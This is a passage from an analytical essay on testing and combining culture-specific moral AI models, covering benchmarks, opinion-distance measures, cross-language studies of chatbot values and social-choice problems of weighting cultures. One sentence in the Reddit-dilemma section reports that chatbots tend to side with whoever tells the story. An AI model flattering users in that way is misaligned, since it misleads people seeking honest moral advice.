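Tests like JETHICS could in principle exist for every culture in a combined system. Passing them all would show that the system received good inputs, but not that its combined verdict was good. Comparing that verdict with each culture's preferred answer can be misleading. In the trolley problem with the large man, MEC diverts the trolley, which neither theory ranks first. If two cultures held those views, the compromise would score zero on a test that used each culture's first choice as the correct answer.

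The 2023 system had the same problem even though it combined theories. Takeshita and colleagues scored its output against commonsense labels, but they did not want a perfect score, because they see a theory's ability to depart from common sense as an advantage. They also think that people will refuse to use a model that departs too far, and they call the right degree of agreement controversial. So nobody can say whether the system's score of 82.3 per cent was too low or too high. They claim that theories make models easier to evaluate, but this advantage applies only to the separate models, not to their combination under MEC.

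Once a developer has chosen a rule and a set of weights, a tester can check the combined verdict against a correct answer, which is the verdict the rule gives when survey results replace the models' predictions. Suppose three culture models each misjudge their own culture's majority view on one yes-or-no question in ten, independently of each other, and a majority vote combines them. Where the three cultures agree, the combined verdict will be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, because at least two models have to err together. Where the cultures divide two to one, it will be wrong about 17 per cent of the time, because an error by either model on the winning side is usually enough to change the verdict. Errors are therefore most common on the questions that divide the cultures, which are the ones the rule was introduced to settle, and an average over all questions would hide this.

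This kind of test takes the rule and the weights as given. Judging whether they were well chosen requires another standard for the output.

### Matching a population

The most common standard is the distribution of opinion in a population. Suppose 80 per cent of people in one culture and 20 per cent in another consider an action acceptable, and the first culture has three times as many members. Weighting the cultures equally gives a target of 50 per cent, while weighting them by population gives 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 20 = 65 per cent.

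Now take a system that simply answers "acceptable", and compare it with the first target by means of the Jensen-Shannon distance. The two distributions are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0), and their average is (0.75, 0.25). With logarithms to base 2, the divergences from the average are

0.5 log(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.25) = 0.208

1 log(1/0.75) = 0.415

Half their sum is 0.311, and the square root of that is 0.56. The table gives the distances for four possible outputs.

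| Output | Distance from the equal-weights target | Distance from the population target |
|---|---|---|
| 50% acceptable | 0 | 0.13 |
| 65% acceptable | 0.13 | 0 |
| "Acceptable" | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| "Unacceptable" | 0.56 | 0.67 |

This standard can't help to choose how much each culture counts, because its target is a weighted sum and the weights must be set first. It also penalises every system that gives a verdict. Under equal weights, the two opposite verdicts are equally bad, and under population weights, the majority's verdict is much further from the target than an uninformative answer of 50 per cent. The standard therefore suits systems that report how opinion divides, which MEC does not do.

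The choice of distance also matters when there are more than two answers. Suppose everyone in a country calls an action "always wrong". A model that predicts "usually wrong" for everyone and one that predicts "never wrong" for everyone would both have the maximum Jensen-Shannon distance of 1 from the country's answers, because this measure ignores the order of the answers. The Wasserstein distance takes order into account and would put the first model much closer. Jo used the Wasserstein distance for survey answers but switched to the total variation distance, which ignores order, for television quiz answers such as "magazines" and "newspapers". Both kinds of measure are relevant to moral questions, since degrees of wrongness have an order but the reasons people give for a judgement usually don't.

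### Where people disagree most

Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, kept the kind of disagreement that the makers of JETHICS discarded. They presented the study in March at EACL, a European conference on language technology. They collected 22,451 posts and their replies from the Reddit forum about quarrels that also supplied many of Delphi's situations. The posts date from the second half of 2024, and each reply contains a verdict and usually some reasons.

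Chatbots have read a great deal of Reddit and tend to side with whoever is telling the story. The team therefore had a language model rewrite each post as a neutral account, and kept only the 1,618 dilemmas that no longer resembled the forum in any of three checks. They then put each dilemma to a chatbot as many times as there were human verdicts, about 32 on average, and calculated

Δ = |share of people who judged the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's answers that did|

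Among the ten single models, the GPT models had the smallest average gap from the human verdicts, at 25 percentage points, followed by the Claude models at 28. A "council" that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model reduced the gap to 22. All of them came close to the human verdicts when more than 90 per cent of people agreed. In the most evenly divided dilemmas, the gap rose to about 30 points for the council and 34 for the GPT models, which often gave the same verdict nearly every time.

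Russo and colleagues remark that people presumably want moral advice most in the grey area, since nobody needs a chatbot to learn that stealing sweets from a toddler is wrong. This complicates evaluation, because a tester can count a different verdict as an error only on questions where nearly everyone agrees, and users need little help with those. When people are divided, the tester can compare percentages but can't call either verdict wrong.

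The gap between the chatbots' answers and people's answers widens as people disagree more, partly because of arithmetic. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would be 5 points off where 95 per cent of people agree and 45 points off where 55 per cent do, however well it understood the dilemmas. The widening gap therefore shows mainly that the chatbots answer too consistently to reproduce the split in people's answers. A person who gave the same considered answer every time would show the same gap.

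The team closed much of the gap. They sorted the reasons in people's replies into 60 values, such as honesty and autonomy, and estimated how often people mention each value when discussing a given topic. Before each answer, they drew a few values at random in those proportions and told the model to judge with those values in mind. The average gap fell from 22 points to 8 overall, from 24 to 11 on 300 new dilemmas, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas where people were most divided.

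That last figure is less informative than it seems. If it covers the dilemmas on which 50 to 60 per cent of people agree, a system that always split its answers in half would also be about 5 points off. But such a system would do badly on the dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, so the low average error across all dilemmas is evidence that the method distinguishes contested cases from clear ones. A developer with similar data from several countries could apply the method to each country's data. Russo and colleagues had data from only one English-speaking forum, and they warn that it probably reflects Anglo-American norms.

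### Coverage and acceptance

A second standard asks whether the output includes the views that people actually hold. Russo and colleagues measured the variety of values in the answers to each dilemma by their normalised entropy:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ) / log *k*

where *p*ᵢ is value *i*'s share of all mentions and *k* is the number of values. It is 0 if every answer appeals to the same value and 1 if all the values appear equally often. People averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46, which rose to 0.52 with the randomly drawn values. The ten values that the models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their mentions, while people's ten favourites made up only 35.2 per cent of theirs.

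A model that named values at random would score close to 1 and beat the humans, so more variety is not always better. Comparing the model with people avoids this problem but makes the population the standard again. Alternatively, someone can list the reasonable views on each question and count how many a reply includes, as in the tests of value coverage for Modular Pluralism. The person who writes the list then decides which cultures' views count as reasonable. A reply can also mention every view on the list and still recommend one of them, so full coverage does not rule out a heavily biased verdict.

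Acceptance by the people affected is a more demanding standard, and it suits combined verdicts better than the other two. People sometimes accept the result of an election they lost because they consider the procedure fair. Similarly, researchers could show a combined verdict to members of a culture whose view lost and ask whether they could accept it and the way the system reached it. None of the experiments on combined models has done this.

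In a related study, Russo and colleagues had a model merge several of its randomly drawn viewpoints into one reply, and asked 100 people to compare such replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas each. Participants rated the merged replies as noticeably more pluralistic and about as clear and useful, but preferred them in only 51.6 per cent of comparisons. The team reports a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.032), but 258 out of 500 is well within the range expected by chance, so the significance presumably comes from the size of the ratings rather than the number of wins. Readers apparently notice pluralism but do not care much about it, at least when they have no personal stake in the answer.

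The format of the output may matter more to people who disagree with the result. The one philosophy student who preferred the 2023 system's ranking to a single verdict said that people can easily dismiss an unexpected verdict, but are likely to accept a ranking to some extent even if they disagree with its top choice.

Acceptance can also be undeserved. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service in Alabama, quotes the philosopher Joshua May on studies in which many ordinary people preferred an AI's ethical reasoning to that of other people, and even to the ethics column of the *New York Times*. May objects that sounding plausible doesn't demonstrate expertise. People in every culture could likewise accept a combined model just because it writes well.

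### The quality of reasons

If a verdict on a disputed question can't be marked right or wrong, one might still assess the reasoning behind it. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that existing tests check whether a model predicts people's verdicts when they should examine how it reasons. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) make a similar case in *Beyond Verdicts*. According to Kierans and colleagues, they found that the few studies of models' justifications mostly check for surface faults or collect subjective ratings, and don't test whether the reasons support the decision. They propose dividing moral reasoning into steps and comparing each with expert standards.

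*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a test of this kind. Each scenario has a list of criteria, and a model earns credit for each one its reasoning meets. The test adjusts scores for length so that a model can't win by mentioning everything. Kierans and colleagues argue that this adjustment rewards terse answers that meet the criteria without revealing much reasoning. If the score were simply the number of criteria met per word, for instance, an answer that met six in 200 words would beat one that met eight in 400. They also point out that a model can mention a consideration without using it. It might list a patient's right to the truth, her family's wishes and the risk of distress, then reach a verdict that depends on none of them.

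They propose having experts in several ethical traditions write down each theory's principles, how the principles apply, and what counts as applying them correctly. This would supply the standard of correctness that was assumed in the 2023 argument. Something similar might work for cultures with a tradition of written moral reasoning. Specialists in Jewish or Islamic law, for example, could check whether a model's argument follows from accepted sources, much as a philosopher can check a utilitarian argument. But the model would then represent the scholars' views, which may differ considerably from those of most people in the culture.

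Assessing the reasons for a combined verdict is even harder, because MEC produces none. A language model could write a justification afterwards, but MEC would have calculated the verdict as a sum without using that justification.

### Performance and competence

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities draw a broader distinction between moral performance, which means producing appropriate answers, and moral competence, which means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence better predicts how a model will behave, and they identify three obstacles to measuring it.

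The first obstacle is that a model may imitate what it was trained on, since its training data includes the standard dilemmas and commentary on them. The team recommends testing with unfamiliar cases, including one in which artificial insemination would make a father his own half-brother. The second obstacle is that many features of a situation can matter, so a tester should vary one detail at a time and see whether the verdict changes when it should. According to UAB Reporter, deceiving one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while doing it on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference.

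The third obstacle, pluralism, complicates the test with varied details. The day of the week is irrelevant to lying, but it matters to an observant Jew deciding whether to work, or to a Catholic deciding whether to eat meat during Lent. A tester can't tell which details are relevant without knowing whose morality the model is supposed to have. Haas and colleagues suggest that a global initiative may be necessary to develop separate evaluations for different cultures. These would suit culture models well, but they would produce conflicting results for a combined model, because a change of day should alter the verdict by one culture's standard but not by another's.

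### Doubts about moral benchmarks

The philosopher Travis LaCroix and the AI researcher Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argue in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics* that no benchmark could measure how ethical an AI system is, because it would need moral facts as its answer key and researchers have no agreed set of them. They recommend speaking of values instead of ethics, because values always belong to someone, so a tester has to state whose values the test measures.

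Talat and colleagues' objection that Delphi can only reproduce its labellers' opinions supports a similar conclusion. Both criticisms still allow culture models to be tested, provided that nobody treats a high score on a Japanese dataset as evidence that the model is right. The advice is harder to follow for a combined model, because it mixes the cultures' values in proportions that the developer chose, and no group of people holds that mixture.

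A more practical objection is that the results are unstable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that a model's apparent closeness to a culture often did not hold when the method changed. Small changes in how the team presented the questions altered the results considerably, closeness on some issues did not predict closeness on others, and instructions to adopt a culture's perspective had erratic effects.

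Models show the same weakness on moral dilemmas. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that chatbots' choices in Moral Machine dilemmas could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Haas and colleagues mention models that gave opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

These findings mostly concern general chatbots, and a model trained on one culture's judgements might answer more consistently. A tester can check this by asking each question in several formats, then comparing how much one culture model's answers vary between formats with how much different culture models' answers vary within one format. If changing the format alters the answers as much as changing the model does, the models' disagreements may have little to do with culture. Under MEC, normalisation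 could then magnify differences that came only from the wording.

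## Whether one general model already varies by culture

If a chatbot already adapted its moral judgements to each user's culture, developers would have much less reason to train separate culture models. The most obvious cue to a user's culture is the language of the conversation. Suppose people in one country rate divorce at 8 on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), while people in another country, who speak a different language, rate it at 3. A chatbot that answers 7 in both languages doesn't adapt to either group. If it answers 8 in the first language and 4 in the second, it is close to both groups' ratings. If it answers 5 and 9, it varies with the language but in the wrong direction, so variation alone doesn't show that a model adapts to a culture.

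### Real conversations with Claude

The largest body of evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own chatbot, Claude. *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, covers 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. The sample includes roughly 5,000 conversations for each pairing of three Claude models with the 20 languages most common on Claude.ai.

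Claude itself marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement or harm reduction, its replies expressed in each conversation. The researchers then condensed the list into four axes based on which values tended to occur together. The table shows the languages in which Claude's replies leaned furthest toward each end of each axis.

| Axis | Furthest towards the first | Furthest towards the second |
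|---|---|---|
| Deference or caution | Arabic | English |
| Warmth or rigour | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
| Depth or brevity | English | Arabic |
| Candour about uncertainty or confident execution | Dutch | Indonesian |

The languages differed most on warmth and rigour. Anthropic suggests that a user who asks in Hindi for Claude's opinion of a business plan may form a different view of its quality from someone who asks about the same plan in Russian.

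These differences are mostly in manner. A chatbot can be warmer in Hindi than in Russian and still give the same verdict on divorce in both. The four axes account for only 15 per cent of the variation in the values Claude expressed, which The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* treats as a limit on what the method can explain. Anthropic also didn't compare Claude's replies with the values of each language's speakers, so the study can't show whether the extra warmth in Arabic suits Arabic speakers or stereotypes them.

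People also use chatbots for different things in different languages, which alone could produce a shift. Anthropic therefore controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. This makes the comparison fairer, but it may also remove some of the adaptation the study is looking for. If a devout user mentions her faith and Claude adjusts its advice, controlling for users' values would tend to remove that adjustment from the results. The study thus measures the effect of language alone, and could miss a model that responds well to what its users say about themselves.

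Using Claude as the rater adds another uncertainty. Some languages require polite phrases that sound warm in translation, and a rater that counts them as warmth would mistake a difference in etiquette for a difference in values.

Claude's replies also differed between models. Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14. If conversations follow a bell curve on this axis, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one about 61 per cent of the time. This gap is modest, but Opus 4.6 also leaned towards deference, so the direction reversed between two versions of Opus. A community that relied on a general model to reflect its values would have to check it again after every update.

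Anthropic says it didn't deliberately choose these variations and doesn't yet know how many of them are desirable. The document that sets out Claude's intended values doesn't specify how those values should differ between languages.

### Twenty-five models on the map of world values

In June 2026, *The Economist* tested moral and social views more directly by putting questions from the World Values Survey to 25 leading models and placing their answers on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), every model but one landed in the half of the map where self-expression is valued above survival. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further towards self-expression than Sweden, the furthest of any country. No model reflected the values of Latin American or African countries.

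Many models were also very secular. Newstream's *The Economist zkoumal hodnoty modelů umělé inteligence* reports that DeepSeek was the most secular model and that the popular GPT models were more secular than Japan, the most secular country. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was an exception. In a blog post discussing the chart, the investor Tunguz (2026) describes Grok as traditional and on its own.

The magazine remarked that the models were often more extreme than the average respondent in every country surveyed. But a country's position on the map is an average, and perhaps half of all Swedes are further towards self-expression than Sweden's. A model placed beyond Sweden on the map could therefore still answer like millions of real people. It couldn't answer like most Nigerians or Mexicans, and a developer might want another model for those users.

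Talkie, whose training text all dates from before 1931, was the only model outside the self-expression half. Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), a blog post that quotes the article at length, reports that Talkie rated God as extremely important and expressed great pride in British citizenship. Talkie is the closest thing in the comparison to a culture model, and it shows that different training text can give a model different values. But nobody ran the World Values Survey before 1931, so there is no way to check how well Talkie's answers match the values of the people who wrote that text.

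The models answered in English, without instructions to represent anyone, so their positions are defaults and don't show what the models could do on request. When Dillion and colleagues asked two models directly for average opinion in 32 countries, they got moderately good estimates, so a model whose own answers resemble those of Swedes may still contain usable information about other countries. The default still matters because someone in Lagos who simply asks whether divorce is wrong will get the default answer.

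### The same questions in other languages

Vicario and colleagues, at the IMT School in Lucca and the University of Florence, tested whether changing the language alone shifts a model's default answers. They took 13 questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and its European counterpart and put them to GPT-4o-mini, a small and now superseded OpenAI model. They used the languages in which interviewers had surveyed each country, and only the language differed between prompts. They asked each question ten times and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the averages by each language's share of the interviews. Nigeria's score, for instance, gives English a weight of 55 per cent, Hausa 28 per cent, Yoruba 14 per cent and Igbo 3 per cent.

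The answers changed considerably with the language, but the changes often did not match how countries actually differ. The answers varied widely on political violence, which people in nearly all countries condemn, but stayed close to Western views on personal questions such as divorce and abortion, on which countries differ greatly.

The paper contradicts itself in one passage, which describes the model as stricter than non-Western populations on these personal questions. This is probably a mistake, because Western countries are more accepting in the surveys. Answers that cluster around their views should therefore be more permissive than opinion elsewhere.

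To see what the model does to the differences between countries, the team calculated

Δ = distance between two countries' survey answers − distance between the model's answers for them

where a positive Δ means that the model makes the two countries look more alike than they are. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference per question. Western and non-Western countries moved closer together, while countries within each group stayed about as far apart or moved slightly further apart, unless they shared a language.

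Some of this convergence follows from the design. All the British interviews and 86 per cent of the Kenyan ones were in English, so the model's scores for the two countries are largely the same. Portugal and Brazil, which both used only Portuguese, get identical scores on every question they share. Shared language can't explain why Sweden and Egypt would converge, but it does limit any system that adapts its moral judgments to the language used. Even a system that matched each language's speakers perfectly would have to give most Kenyans and Britons the same morality.

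Findings differ on how much the language of the questions matters. Han and Liu gave GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey items in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and found that the answers clustered by language more than by model. But IT Brief New Zealand reports that when Mohammad Atari's team translated its survey questions into Spanish, the results hardly changed. Both can be true if a model's answers shift noticeably between languages but still most resemble those of the same people. Spanish and English may also be closer to each other in the training text than Chinese and English are.

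A model that handles a language poorly can appear to have different moral views in that language. Farid, Lin and colleagues (*One Model, Many Morals*, 2025) machine-translated ETHICS and a smaller set of dilemmas about breaking rules into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu, then tested seven openly available models. Verdicts in Hindi and Urdu differed most from those in the other languages. The models' explanations in those two languages appealed more to duty and divine command, while those in English and Spanish appealed more to consequences and social agreement.

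Farid and colleagues connect this pattern to survey findings on South Asian values, and their checks suggest that the translations mostly kept their meaning. But the models also failed more often in Hindi and Urdu to produce an answer in the requested format, which suggests confusion rather than cultural difference. The team had no judgements from Hindi or Urdu speakers to show which explanation is right. The accuracy scores can't show this either, because they measure agreement with the labels of the original English datasets, so a model could lose marks for answering exactly as Urdu speakers would.

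### The morals people draw from stories

In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked what lesson a story teaches instead of using survey questions, which are an unusual way to express a moral view. They took plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different main language, and machine-translated every summary into all 14 languages. Three people read each of the resulting 196 passages in their own language and wrote a moral, for a total of 588. Seven models did the same task. In the main test, Wu and Piper prompted the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country, which is more help than they would get in an ordinary conversation.

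Wu and Piper compared the morals by cosine similarity, a measure of how close two sentences are in meaning. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote morals that were closer to an individual person's than two people's morals were to each other. But nearly all the models' morals varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, GPT-4o's moral included the idea of justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models' morals varied more than people's, but they matched the human ones less closely. Prompting in the local language made Gemini's morals more varied and GPT-4o's less varied, and both still varied less than people's.

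Wu and Piper interpret this as a loss of cultural diversity, but most of the missing variety may reflect differences between individuals, since even people who share a language draw different lessons from the same story. Morals from two people who spoke different languages had an average similarity of 0.42. Morals from two people who shared a language scored only 0.011 higher, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-4o and Gemini supplied one moral per passage, so the study can't separate a model's variation between languages from its variation within one. A model that answered like one consistent person would also look too uniform.

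Readers didn't seem to mind the uniformity. In more than 2,100 comparisons, people slightly preferred morals written by someone from their own culture to those written by other people, but they preferred GPT-4o's morals to both. A developer who judged a general model by its popularity could therefore miss the loss of variety.

### Models from different countries

Models built in one country for its own market are the closest existing equivalent to culture models. If they reflected local morality, a developer could combine them instead of training new ones. In the most direct test, Haslett and colleagues gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and the World Values Survey to ten Chinese and ten American models, and found American values in the Chinese models.

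The *Economist* chart also shows little grouping by country. Tunguz points out that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash is next to Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and that OpenAI's GPT-4o almost overlaps with DeepSeek R1. Another DeepSeek model is at the opposite end of the secular axis from R1, so two models from the same Chinese company can differ more than a Chinese model and an American one.

Models' answers differ more clearly by country on political questions. Chinese models give answers that contradict the claim that Taiwan is an independent country, although Mediafax notes that many of them give progressive answers on same-sex marriage and civil rights. In a study described by PsyPost, differences in how models portrayed political figures largely matched the region where the models were built. Western models generally gave more positive portrayals of figures associated with human rights and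 inclusivity. Combining today's national models might therefore produce a real range of views on Taiwan, but with almost no variation on divorce.

Local text can reflect a government's views as well as a population's. In research described by *The Economist* and quoted by Why Evolution Is True, Hannah Waight and her colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 and other models in English and 37 other languages. The less media freedom a country had, the more the answers in its language favoured its government, compared with the answers in English. Waight's team attributes this to state-controlled media in the training data. A culture model trained on local newspapers in a country with a censored press could therefore match official opinion better than public opinion.

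## Whether any combination can avoid privileging one culture

A developer who combines culture models has to make several moral decisions before any model returns a verdict. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this is true of every plan to have AI follow the combined ethical views of society. Many combined views are possible, and the result depends on whose views count (standing), how developers identify those views (measurement), and how they combine them (aggregation).

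### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Even counting people requires deciding who has standing, meaning whose views count. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and elections exclude them. Nigeria has nearly twice as many people as Japan but only about a quarter more people aged 15 or over, so counting children gives Nigeria much more influence relative to Japan. Baum asks the same question about violent criminals, future generations and animals. If culture models guided robots that manage livestock, no set of weights would represent the animals, because every model would have learned from people.

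Different ways of measuring the same people's values can also give very different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, which found annual rates from −6 per cent to infinity. At −6 per cent, a harm 50 years away counts about 22 times as much as the same harm today, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from the researchers' methods. People's behaviour can also differ from their answers to questionnaires, as when an environmentalist drives fast. A developer would need a moral view of her own to decide which method gives the better answer.

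Some researchers propose using the views people would hold after long reflection. Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's views. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong.

Aggregation can happen without anyone planning it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from everyone who talked to it, so the users who most persistently taught it obscenities had the most influence. Similarly, people who post often would have more influence on a culture model trained on forum posts.

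Baum adds that developers can't leave these decisions to the AI or to a vote, because a vote needs rules of its own. Suppose cultures P, Q and R, with 60, 25 and 15 per cent of the population, vote on whether to weight cultures equally or by population, and each supports the option that gives it more influence. If their votes are weighted equally, Q and R outvote P and keep equal weights. If their votes are weighted by population, P outvotes Q and R and keeps population weights.

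Some developers may favour combining views to avoid making ethical decisions, but Baum concludes that this reason fails completely. Baum and Slavkovik (2025; a different Baum) agree in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere, often where they are harder to see. They don't conclude that developers should stop combining views, but they want the assumptions to be explicit and open to challenge and revision.

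### Equal cultures or equal people

If every country had one model with equal weight, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, would count as much as India, with over 1.4 billion. If weights followed population instead, India and China would together have about 35 per cent of the total, and Tuvalu would have almost none.

The United States faced this choice in 1787 and adopted both options, dividing House seats by population and giving each state two senators. Baum explains the equal number of senators as protection for small states against a permanent majority. The drawback is that Wyoming has as many senators as California, which has nearly 70 times as many people.

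Weights based on population don't necessarily give people equal influence either. If each model reports only its culture's majority view, a person can affect the joint verdict only by tipping that majority. In a culture of *n* people who make up their minds independently, the chance of doing so is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*. If there are many cultures and none dominates, a person's influence is then proportional to

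*w*/√*n*

where *w* is the culture's weight. With weights based on population, someone in a culture 100 times larger has ten times the influence. With equal weights, she has a tenth of it. Influence is equal only if the weights are proportional to √*n*, as Lionel Penrose showed in 1946. People in the same culture don't form their opinions independently, so the square root is only a rough guide. The problem disappears if each model reports what share of its people hold each view.

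Population weights could also give people an incentive to change the population. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, a summary of a later paper by Seth Baum, mentions fertility policy and genocide as ways to alter society's combined values.

### Three reasons for combining

The right weights depend on why one is combining cultures in the first place.

| Reason for combining | What a culture's weight should reflect | Need for a joint verdict |
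|---|---|---|
| Cultures are evidence about a moral truth | How reliable and how independent its judgements are | Yes, as the best estimate of the truth |
| Morality is relative to culture | 1 for the culture whose norms apply and 0 for the others | None |
| People who disagree need fair terms | How many of its members the decision affects, and how much | Only where they must share one decision |

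Suppose there is a moral truth, and culture *i* gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate joint verdict gives each culture the weight

*w*ᵢ = log[*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

With natural logarithms, a culture that is right 75 per cent of the time gets a weight of 1.10, one right 60 per cent of the time gets 0.41, and one right half the time gets 0. A culture that is right only 40 per cent of the time gets −0.41, so its approval of an act counts against the act. This weighting was not meant to give cultures equal respect, and few people would say that it does.

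Independence matters as much as reliability. If nine independent cultures are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 73 per cent of the time. If all nine took their view from the same scripture or colonial legal code, they would provide no more evidence than one culture. Nobody can estimate *p*ᵢ, the probability that culture *i* is right, without already knowing some correct moral answers. Baum, like Talat and colleagues, raises this difficulty about the wisdom of crowds.

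Relativists hold that an act is right or wrong only by the norms of some culture, so they would not want a joint verdict. People drive on the left in Britain and on the right in France, and both arrangements work, but averaging them would put drivers in the middle of the road. A relativist would want the British answer in Britain and the French one in France. But relativism doesn't settle cases where two cultures' norms both apply, such as when a couple from different cultures disagree about divorce.

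The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in 1972 that relativism doesn't imply a duty to respect all cultures equally, though people often infer one from it. Such a duty would be a moral rule that applies everywhere, and relativists hold that there are no such rules. A consistent relativist has to say that members of an intolerant culture act rightly, by their own norms, when they are intolerant.

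Fairness is the best reason for a joint verdict. If a hospital in Toronto needs one policy on telling patients that they are dying, its patients, their families and its staff have a claim to influence it. The weights on the models should reflect those people, not the world's population or a list of its cultures. AI-Humanity's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A community whose burial ground lies in the path of a new road would then have more say over the route than numbers alone would give a much larger group of drivers. The talk also recommends some randomness, which would let smaller groups sometimes win.

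### Dissenters within a culture

A fair division between cultures can still be unfair to people within them. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin (1998) raises this problem about special legal rights for minority cultures, such as exemptions from general laws. She argues that defenders of these rights pay too little attention to differences within a group, especially between men and women, and to private life, where much of the inequality occurs. She observes that male elites around the world often answer complaints about women's rights with "But this is our culture".

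In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, a 2001 talk, Okin describes an Indian woman whose husband divorced her after 40 years of marriage. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. Many Muslims objected to the court's interference in their law, and in 1986 the government passed an act that, on Okin's account, overturned the judgment. A moral model trained on public statements from that period could easily have learned the community leaders' position as the morality of Indian Muslims, because divorced women would have had little part in producing its training data.

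A representative survey avoids some of this because it asks women as well as men, but a model trained on the majority answer can still hide disagreement between them. Suppose 80 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in a country think that a husband may divorce his wife without her consent. With equal numbers of men and women, 55 per cent of the population agrees, so the model will label the practice acceptable. If three countries all divide this way, their models will all give the same verdict, which 70 per cent of the women in each country reject. Since most moral variation lies within countries, similar cases are probably common.

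Asking women separately doesn't settle how to interpret their answers. Okin thinks that older women may defend customs that have shaped their whole lives, and wants younger women to be given particular attention. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to an earlier essay of hers, Parekh finds it patronising to treat women who disagree with feminists as victims of indoctrination, though he accepts that some are. He mentions Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who freely wore headscarves, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Bhabha writes in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow* that seeking out younger women sounds a little like "divide and rule". Okin replies in *Susan Okin Responds* that young women often have the most at stake and disagree among themselves about whether such customs express their identity or restrict them.

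A developer can at least record each contributor's age and sex and report where the groups differ. She could also train a separate model for each group, but then she has to decide which divisions justify separate models.

### Norms that harm people

Accurate culture models will reproduce harmful norms along with harmless ones. A developer who filters out the harmful norms needs a standard for recognising them, and some cultures will see that standard as foreign. If she doesn't filter, norms that permit abuse will influence the combined output.

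*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes two layers. A universal layer sets a minimum standard, which the system learns from ethical theories and from cases where following a theory leads to an indefensible result. A local layer then adds a culture's own norms and priorities, as long as they meet that standard. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which results are indefensible.

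Parekh and Okin would set the minimum at different levels. Parekh would require only respect for certain basic rights. He considers forced marriage and the removal of a girl's clitoris wrong on any moral view, but thinks that judging other cultures becomes difficult beyond obvious physical and psychological harm. He asks whether a state should forbid plural marriage if it is open to both sexes, or stop an adult woman from choosing to have her clitoris removed after her last child. Okin replies that one should treat this woman like a man who wanted his penis removed for the same reason, and suggest a psychiatrist or marriage counsellor before a surgeon. She also argues that any group seeking official recognition in a liberal society should first reform its teaching and practices to secure basic equality, a condition that would exclude far more than Parekh's minimum.

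International human rights seem to offer a standard that doesn't belong to one culture. The final programme of the 1995 UN women's conference in Beijing declared that states must protect human rights whatever their cultural systems. Okin points out that many activists in poorer countries, not only Western feminists, wanted an end to cultural excuses. But she reports that countries have made more reservations to the UN convention on discrimination against women than to any other human rights document, mostly on cultural or religious grounds. The convention on racial discrimination has no such reservations. Agreement is therefore weakest on marriage and divorce, two of the subjects on which a developer would most need a filter.

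A minimum standard is easier to defend than a complete morality because it overrides cultures on fewer questions, and people can argue about a published list of excluded norms. But it does privilege cultures that accept it over those that don't, and a developer who uses one should disclose this.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people hold what Baum calls protected values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. If a culture's model gave a forbidden act a score of minus infinity, the act would lose under any positive weight for that model. If one culture absolutely forbade an act and another absolutely forbade refraining from it, both options would score minus infinity and the weighted sum could not rank them.

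Limiting the scores removes the infinities but misrepresents the people who hold these values. Under variance normalisation, a culture that considers an act an unforgivable sin may have no more influence on the decision than one that finds the act slightly rude.

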